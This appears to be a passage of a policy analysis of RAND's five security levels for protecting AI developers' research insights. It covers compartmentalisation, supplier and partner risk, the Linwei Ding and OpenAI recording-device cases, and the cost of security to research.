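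The experts worried most about human sources. An intelligence officer who wants weights needs somebody to knowingly steal a copy of a huge file, but one who wants an insight may only need a friendly conversation. In this technique, which spies call elicitation, the questions seem innocent and the person answering doesn't realise what they have given away. AI research grew out of universities, where people expect to discuss their work, and a researcher at a conference may not know which details their employer regards as secret. Filters on the company's network won't detect the conversation. Former employees pose a similar problem, since they may not recognise that something they learned on the job is proprietary.

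The experts also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, compromised software and careless former employees. These routes depend more on a company's mistakes than on an attacker's skill, so closing them is the cheapest way to improve security.

### What each level adds

The levels are cumulative, so a company at ISL3 also has everything in ISL1 and ISL2.

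| Level | Whom it should stop | Main additions | Cost in daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of computers and networks, test models closed to the public internet | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers working alone | Need-to-know sharing, encrypted devices, exit procedures for leavers | Low |
| ISL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Sensitivity labels, formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices or USB drives | Noticeable |
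| ISL4 | Most operations by leading states | Separate encryption keys, access only in pairs, isolated networks, shielded rooms, travel limits | Likely to reshape the company |
| ISL5 | Most top-priority operations by leading states | Guarded facilities, security clearances, no remote work, staff limited to one compartment | Security comes before keeping systems running |

The first two levels consist mostly of practices that any company with trade secrets should already follow. ISL1 includes confidentiality agreements that specifically mention insights. ISL2 adds training for researchers on how spies approach people, and protection for staff who report security problems.

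At ISL3, the company labels every sensitive document, and software uses the label to limit where staff can save it. Security staff learn each employee's normal pattern of access and investigate departures from it. Researchers have to clear their desks and whiteboards, and can't copy text freely from one program to another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think an ordinary company could do most of this, since defence contractors already work this way.

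ISL4 extends into employees' private lives. Staff with access to the most sensitive insights must report relationships that could expose them to pressure and get approval for foreign travel. The company reviews their papers, blog posts and social media profiles, and may search their bags as they leave. It also requires people in powerful roles to take holidays, because a stand-in may notice something wrong. Researchers may work remotely only from a few approved places.

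At ISL5, staff can discuss the protected work only inside approved facilities and may have to live on site. Only people cleared by one country have access, and the work is not routinely shared with foreign staff or governments. RAND describes the first four levels as likely to stop the attackers they are designed for, but says only that one could "plausibly" claim the same for ISL5.

Secure buildings and vetting systems for the top two levels can take years to set up, so a company that waits until it has insights worth a billion-dollar operation to steal will have started too late.

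### Compartmentalisation in practice

A company cannot lock all its insights in one place, so RAND's main answer is to ensure that few people or computers hold a complete set. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional company whose training team has found a way to train models with much less computing power. A researcher there who chooses training data needs to know how the method's efficiency depends on the data.

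With no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole training recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves it on her laptop. At ISL1, the company encrypts and logs the exchange, but any employee can still open the training team's files, so a thief needs only one employee's password to read them.

At ISL2 she can't open those files. Her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends her a summary of the effect she is interested in. This relies entirely on managers' good judgement.

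ISL3 turns the habit into a formal system of compartments, each with a meaningless codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. Someone on the training team writes a summary that leaves out the technique and sends it through a channel that records every transfer. The system raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged anything before. An insider who tried to collect material from several compartments would trigger a series of such alerts.

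At ISL4, two people must approve a request for a summary. Each copy of the summary carries a unique mark, and the recipient's computer tracks any document based on it and blocks attempts to export that document. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a thief who controlled every server in one compartment still couldn't read the files in another.

At ISL5, the person requesting information about a method doesn't even know who works on it. An administrator who can't read the technical content passes on the request, two researchers write a summary, and a security officer checks it. Two people then carry the summary on a storage device to a handover point. An attacker who wanted the information in both compartments would need a separate operation against each.

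The researcher gets an answer to her question at every level, but from ISL2 on she gets nothing else. She is therefore unlikely to notice if the method behaves oddly with a kind of data that nobody thought to ask about. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which makes ISL5's ban on working in more than one top compartment particularly difficult.

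### Suppliers and software

Besides contractors, a developer's insights may reach cloud providers, companies that run chat and code-storage services, and security firms whose products can read source code.

At ISL3, staff review each piece of outside software and lock its version, so a new release can't enter the company's systems unnoticed. This would have kept out the malicious software behind the Mercor breach, provided the company had locked a clean version. Staff also open unfamiliar code only on systems that hold no insights. ISL4 requires an up-to-date list of every component, independent checks for hardware tampering in transit, and a ban on coding assistants that send text to another firm. At ISL5, different compartments buy from different suppliers, so one compromised supplier doesn't expose them all.

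These rules apply to what a developer brings in. RAND's detailed rules for sending sensitive material out apply to transfers between compartments of the same company, and they need some adapting to cover transfers to a partner.

### A technique shared with a partner

Suppose a developer has a training technique that cuts its computing bill by a third, and it wants 12 engineers at a cloud company to adapt the company's software to the technique. The engineers need to know how data will move between the chips, but not the settings that make the technique effective or the record of failed experiments, which would save a rival a good deal of time.

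At ISL2, the head of the developer's training team decides what the engineers need and sends them a three-page specification over an encrypted channel. The engineers' laptops are encrypted, and the cloud company cancels the access of anyone who leaves the project. A hacker who takes over one engineer's account gets the specification but not the full technique. But only good judgment stops an engineer from forwarding the specification to a colleague, or the developer's staff from attaching the full design document to save time.

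At ISL3, the technique has a codeword, and the 12 engineers sign an agreement that mentions it. The specification goes through a logged channel to laptops that the cloud company manages, where software blocks copying to USB drives and personal accounts, though the engineers can still remember what they read. If one engineer starts opening files late at night from an unfamiliar place, the cloud company's security staff investigate. They must also agree to tell the developer. RAND's rules don't cover this because they assume one security team.

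At ISL4, two of the developer's staff approve each transfer. Every engineer receives a traceable copy that expires when the project ends. The engineers work in a controlled room on an isolated network, without the coding assistant they normally use. The cloud company has to build that room and vet the people in it to protect the developer's secret, so it may well refuse or ask the developer to pay.

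The developer's security level matters much less if the partner's is lower. The following table assumes that each company holds a complete copy of the technique, and that a capable gang has a 20% chance each year of stealing it from a company at ISL2, 8% at ISL3 and 2% at ISL4. RAND gives no such probabilities, and the real ones could be very different.

| Developer | Partner | Chance that the gang gets the technique |
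|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | ISL2 | 36% |
| ISL3 | ISL2 | 26% |
| ISL4 | ISL2 | 22% |
| ISL3 | ISL3 | 15% |
| ISL4 | ISL3 | 10% |
| ISL4 | ISL4 | 4% |

The risk of a leak can't fall below the partner's 20%, however much the developer spends on its own security. Two companies at ISL3 are safer than one at ISL4 and one at ISL2, so a developer already at ISL3 would do better to help its partner reach ISL3 than to move up to ISL4 alone.

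The developer can also share less with the partner. If the specification is worth a quarter as much to a thief as the full technique, a developer at ISL4 with a partner at ISL2 can expect to lose about 7% of the technique's value a year, compared with about 22% if it shares everything. This is the best option when the partner can't afford better security. A university laboratory or small evaluator is unlikely to have staff who monitor behaviour around the clock, so a developer that insisted on ISL3 would share nothing with them. It could instead let them work on the developer's computers, or share a test and its results without the training method.

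### The Google conviction

Linwei Ding's case is a good test of ISL3, the level meant to stop insiders. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. By then he had founded an AI company in China and told investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

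In August the trial judge threw out part of Linwei Ding's January 2026 conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge found that the evidence did not prove Ding knew or intended, while taking the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). The seven convictions for stealing trade secrets stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

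ISL2 might have reduced his access, since his lawyers argued that thousands of employees had access to the documents, but its exit procedures would have come too late. ISL3's labels might not have stopped him either. According to the March 2024 indictment, he copied text from the files into Apple's Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, so the uploads may not have carried any label. ISL3's limits on copying text into unapproved programs address this method more directly. ISL4 would add software that tries to track material copied out of a protected file.

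It is less certain that monitoring for unusual behaviour would have worked, since Google already did some of it. According to the indictment, Google monitored and logged certain data transfers and automatically analysed badge and login records, yet Ding kept uploading for nearly a year. He took an average of about six pages a day, far too few to trigger an alert for bulk copying. A personal account on Google's own cloud service may also have looked less suspicious than one on a competitor's. Prosecutors said that he had an intern use his badge while he was in China, so that he would appear to be at the office. Door records alone would not have revealed this, but comparing them with travel and other activity, as ISL4 does, would have had a better chance of catching it.

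A company can therefore have some of the monitoring in RAND's scheme and still miss a patient insider. We can't tell from this case whether the full set of ISL3 measures would have stopped him. RAND's definition of an insight also excludes computing hardware, so the chip designs he took arguably fall outside it. The software that coordinates thousands of chips fits the definition better.

### The recording-device charges at OpenAI

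The October 2026 charges against an OpenAI engineer test the scheme differently because they concern speech instead of files. No court has ruled on the allegations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the engineer hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room where people often discussed unpublished research and product plans. The engineer had no authority to enter the room, and staff reportedly found the recorder about two days later.

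The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) adds that the device was a microcontroller that sells for $24. OpenAI recovered no files from the device's memory card. The room had no camera at the time, but OpenAI later installed one, which allegedly recorded the engineer checking behind the television. His lawyer calls the allegations "wholly out of character" and stresses that the charge is illegal recording, not acting for a foreign government.

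If the allegations are true, a hobbyist could have afforded the equipment, and the attacker's advantage was being inside the building. RAND would count him as an insider, whom ISL3 should stop. But none of the measures ISL3 adds for insights is aimed directly at a hidden microphone in a meeting room. Its one new physical measure stops people from looking in through windows. ISL4 is the first level to ban unapproved devices in secure areas and to require monitoring for unexpected radio signals. Even that monitoring would not detect a recorder that stores sound without transmitting it. A company at ISL3 would be wise to add a cheap precaution from outside the scheme, such as locking the rooms where executives discuss research and searching them regularly.

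The case also involves one of RAND's newer concerns, that an internal AI tool with broad access can find information for staff who shouldn't have it. A court filing alleges that the engineer used a tool for OpenAI employees to find documents about executives' travel and which officials were likely to attend certain meetings, according to a Reuters report republished by NDTV. Each document may have seemed harmless to whoever stored it, but a tool that can search all of them makes it easier to combine their contents and learn something that no single document reveals.

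### Who could see what at OpenAI

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that employees had warned about lax security since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, and anyone with access to it could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on Slack and GitHub, a code-storage service. In 2023 an outsider broke in and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI says that the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, so those channels apparently contained the GPT-4 details.

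This description resembles ISL1, where any employee's account gives access to nearly everything. OpenAI disputes part of it, saying that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, that its main repository contains neither model weights nor critical details of its models, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI protects a few projects at ISL2 or ISL3 and leaves the rest more open. RAND's scheme allows this approach, but the approach works only if the company correctly identifies which projects matter.

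The repository's size may once have protected it, because a thief would have struggled to find anything useful in so much code. AI agents can now search it, which weakens RAND's assumption that large and complicated insights are naturally harder to steal.

AI also helps attackers get in. Hacktron AI, a security firm, said that three of its researchers used an Anthropic model in July to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems, including the main repository. In number, they were closer to RAND's lone professional than to its ten-person gang. The experts judged what each kind of attacker could do in May 2025, so a company that relies on those judgements today may choose too low a security level.

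OpenAI is not unusual in this. Cathedral Systems, a start-up, said in October that it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic mentioned only business contacts and basic account records among the data accessed.

### What security costs research

RAND's experts agreed on the value of compartments, the danger from insiders and most of ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed about physical security. Some from ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against state attackers. Each group was probably generalising from the attackers it knew best.

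The argument over productivity was more heated. Both sides largely accepted that strong security would slow research and that states would try to steal the insights. They disagreed about whether protecting the insights was worth the disruption, and the report leaves that decision to each company.

If extra security slows a developer's research by a fraction *s*, the developer loses 12 × *s* months of progress a year. If a theft would bring a follower *V* months closer, the security preserves more of the developer's lead than the slowdown takes away only when it reduces the yearly chance of theft by more than 12 × *s* ÷ *V*.

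| Slowdown from security | Theft worth 2 months | Theft worth 5 months | Theft worth 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| 10% | 60 points | 24 points | 10 points |
| 25% | Never worthwhile | 60 points | 25 points |

Each entry is the reduction, in percentage points, at which the developer breaks even. The five-month figure is the earlier estimate for a method that cuts the computing power needed to a third. The two-month figure is the most that leaking such a method could gain a follower who would soon have found it anyway. Measures that slow research by 1% are worthwhile for almost any insight that matters. A 10% slowdown is hard to justify for one method that soon loses its value, but much easier to justify for a collection of methods worth a year. RAND doesn't estimate the slowdown at any of its security levels, so a company would have to measure it. The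 company could also apply the strictest rules only to a small team, though that team's speed may matter most.

The calculation covers only the lead over one follower. A company also worries about competitors at home, who gain whenever it slows down. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so intense. This may be changing. One person told Reuters that an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security in August.

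These controls can also hinder safety research. Someone who wants to understand why a model misbehaves often needs to know how the company trained it, and compartments can withhold that information. Outside scientists would see less at ISL4, because security staff review papers before publication. ISL4 also includes monitoring employees' communications for signs of betrayal, which could make a researcher afraid to discuss a genuine safety concern. ISL2's protection for staff who report security problems would need to cover safety concerns as well, and to remain in place at the higher levels.

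### Proposals for government help

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that companies can reach the top two levels alone. A company cannot issue security clearances, and it may need government help to vet staff, approve secure buildings or check that nobody has tampered with its hardware. They suggest that companies that expect to need this protection start talking to national security agencies early.

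Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (30 November 2026) made a more forceful proposal in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*. They argue that Washington must treat the security of leading AI companies as its own national security responsibility, not a business decision for the companies. If DePue is right about the pressure to move fast, they have a good case, because companies will choose less security than the public would want.

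But a government that pays for security will expect a say in what it protects and who may see it, which could exclude outside evaluators much as classification would. RAND's scheme can't settle disputes over these decisions, because it applies only after someone has decided which insights to protect. A government could avoid some of these disputes by offering companies optional services, such as background checks and warnings about particular spies.

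So far the government's most visible contribution has been prosecution. The FBI's director said after the OpenAI arrest that protecting American AI was among the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. But Ding's sentence of less than a year is a weak deterrent if the secrets are worth tens of millions of dollars, and a trial can't undo a leak to a competitor.

Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, has called for stronger federal safeguards and warned about foreign nationals working at AI companies, Mint reported. The men in the two insider cases were both permanent residents of the United States, so the deemed-export rule did not apply to them. ISL5's clearance requirement would probably have excluded both, but it would also exclude most of the other foreign researchers these companies depend on.

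Government help could do more good at the lower security levels. Many of the largest developers' contractors and evaluators cannot afford ISL3, although the developers can. Subsidising monitoring or secure workspaces for these smaller organisations would improve security on the weaker side of each exchange and give developers less reason to stop sharing with them.
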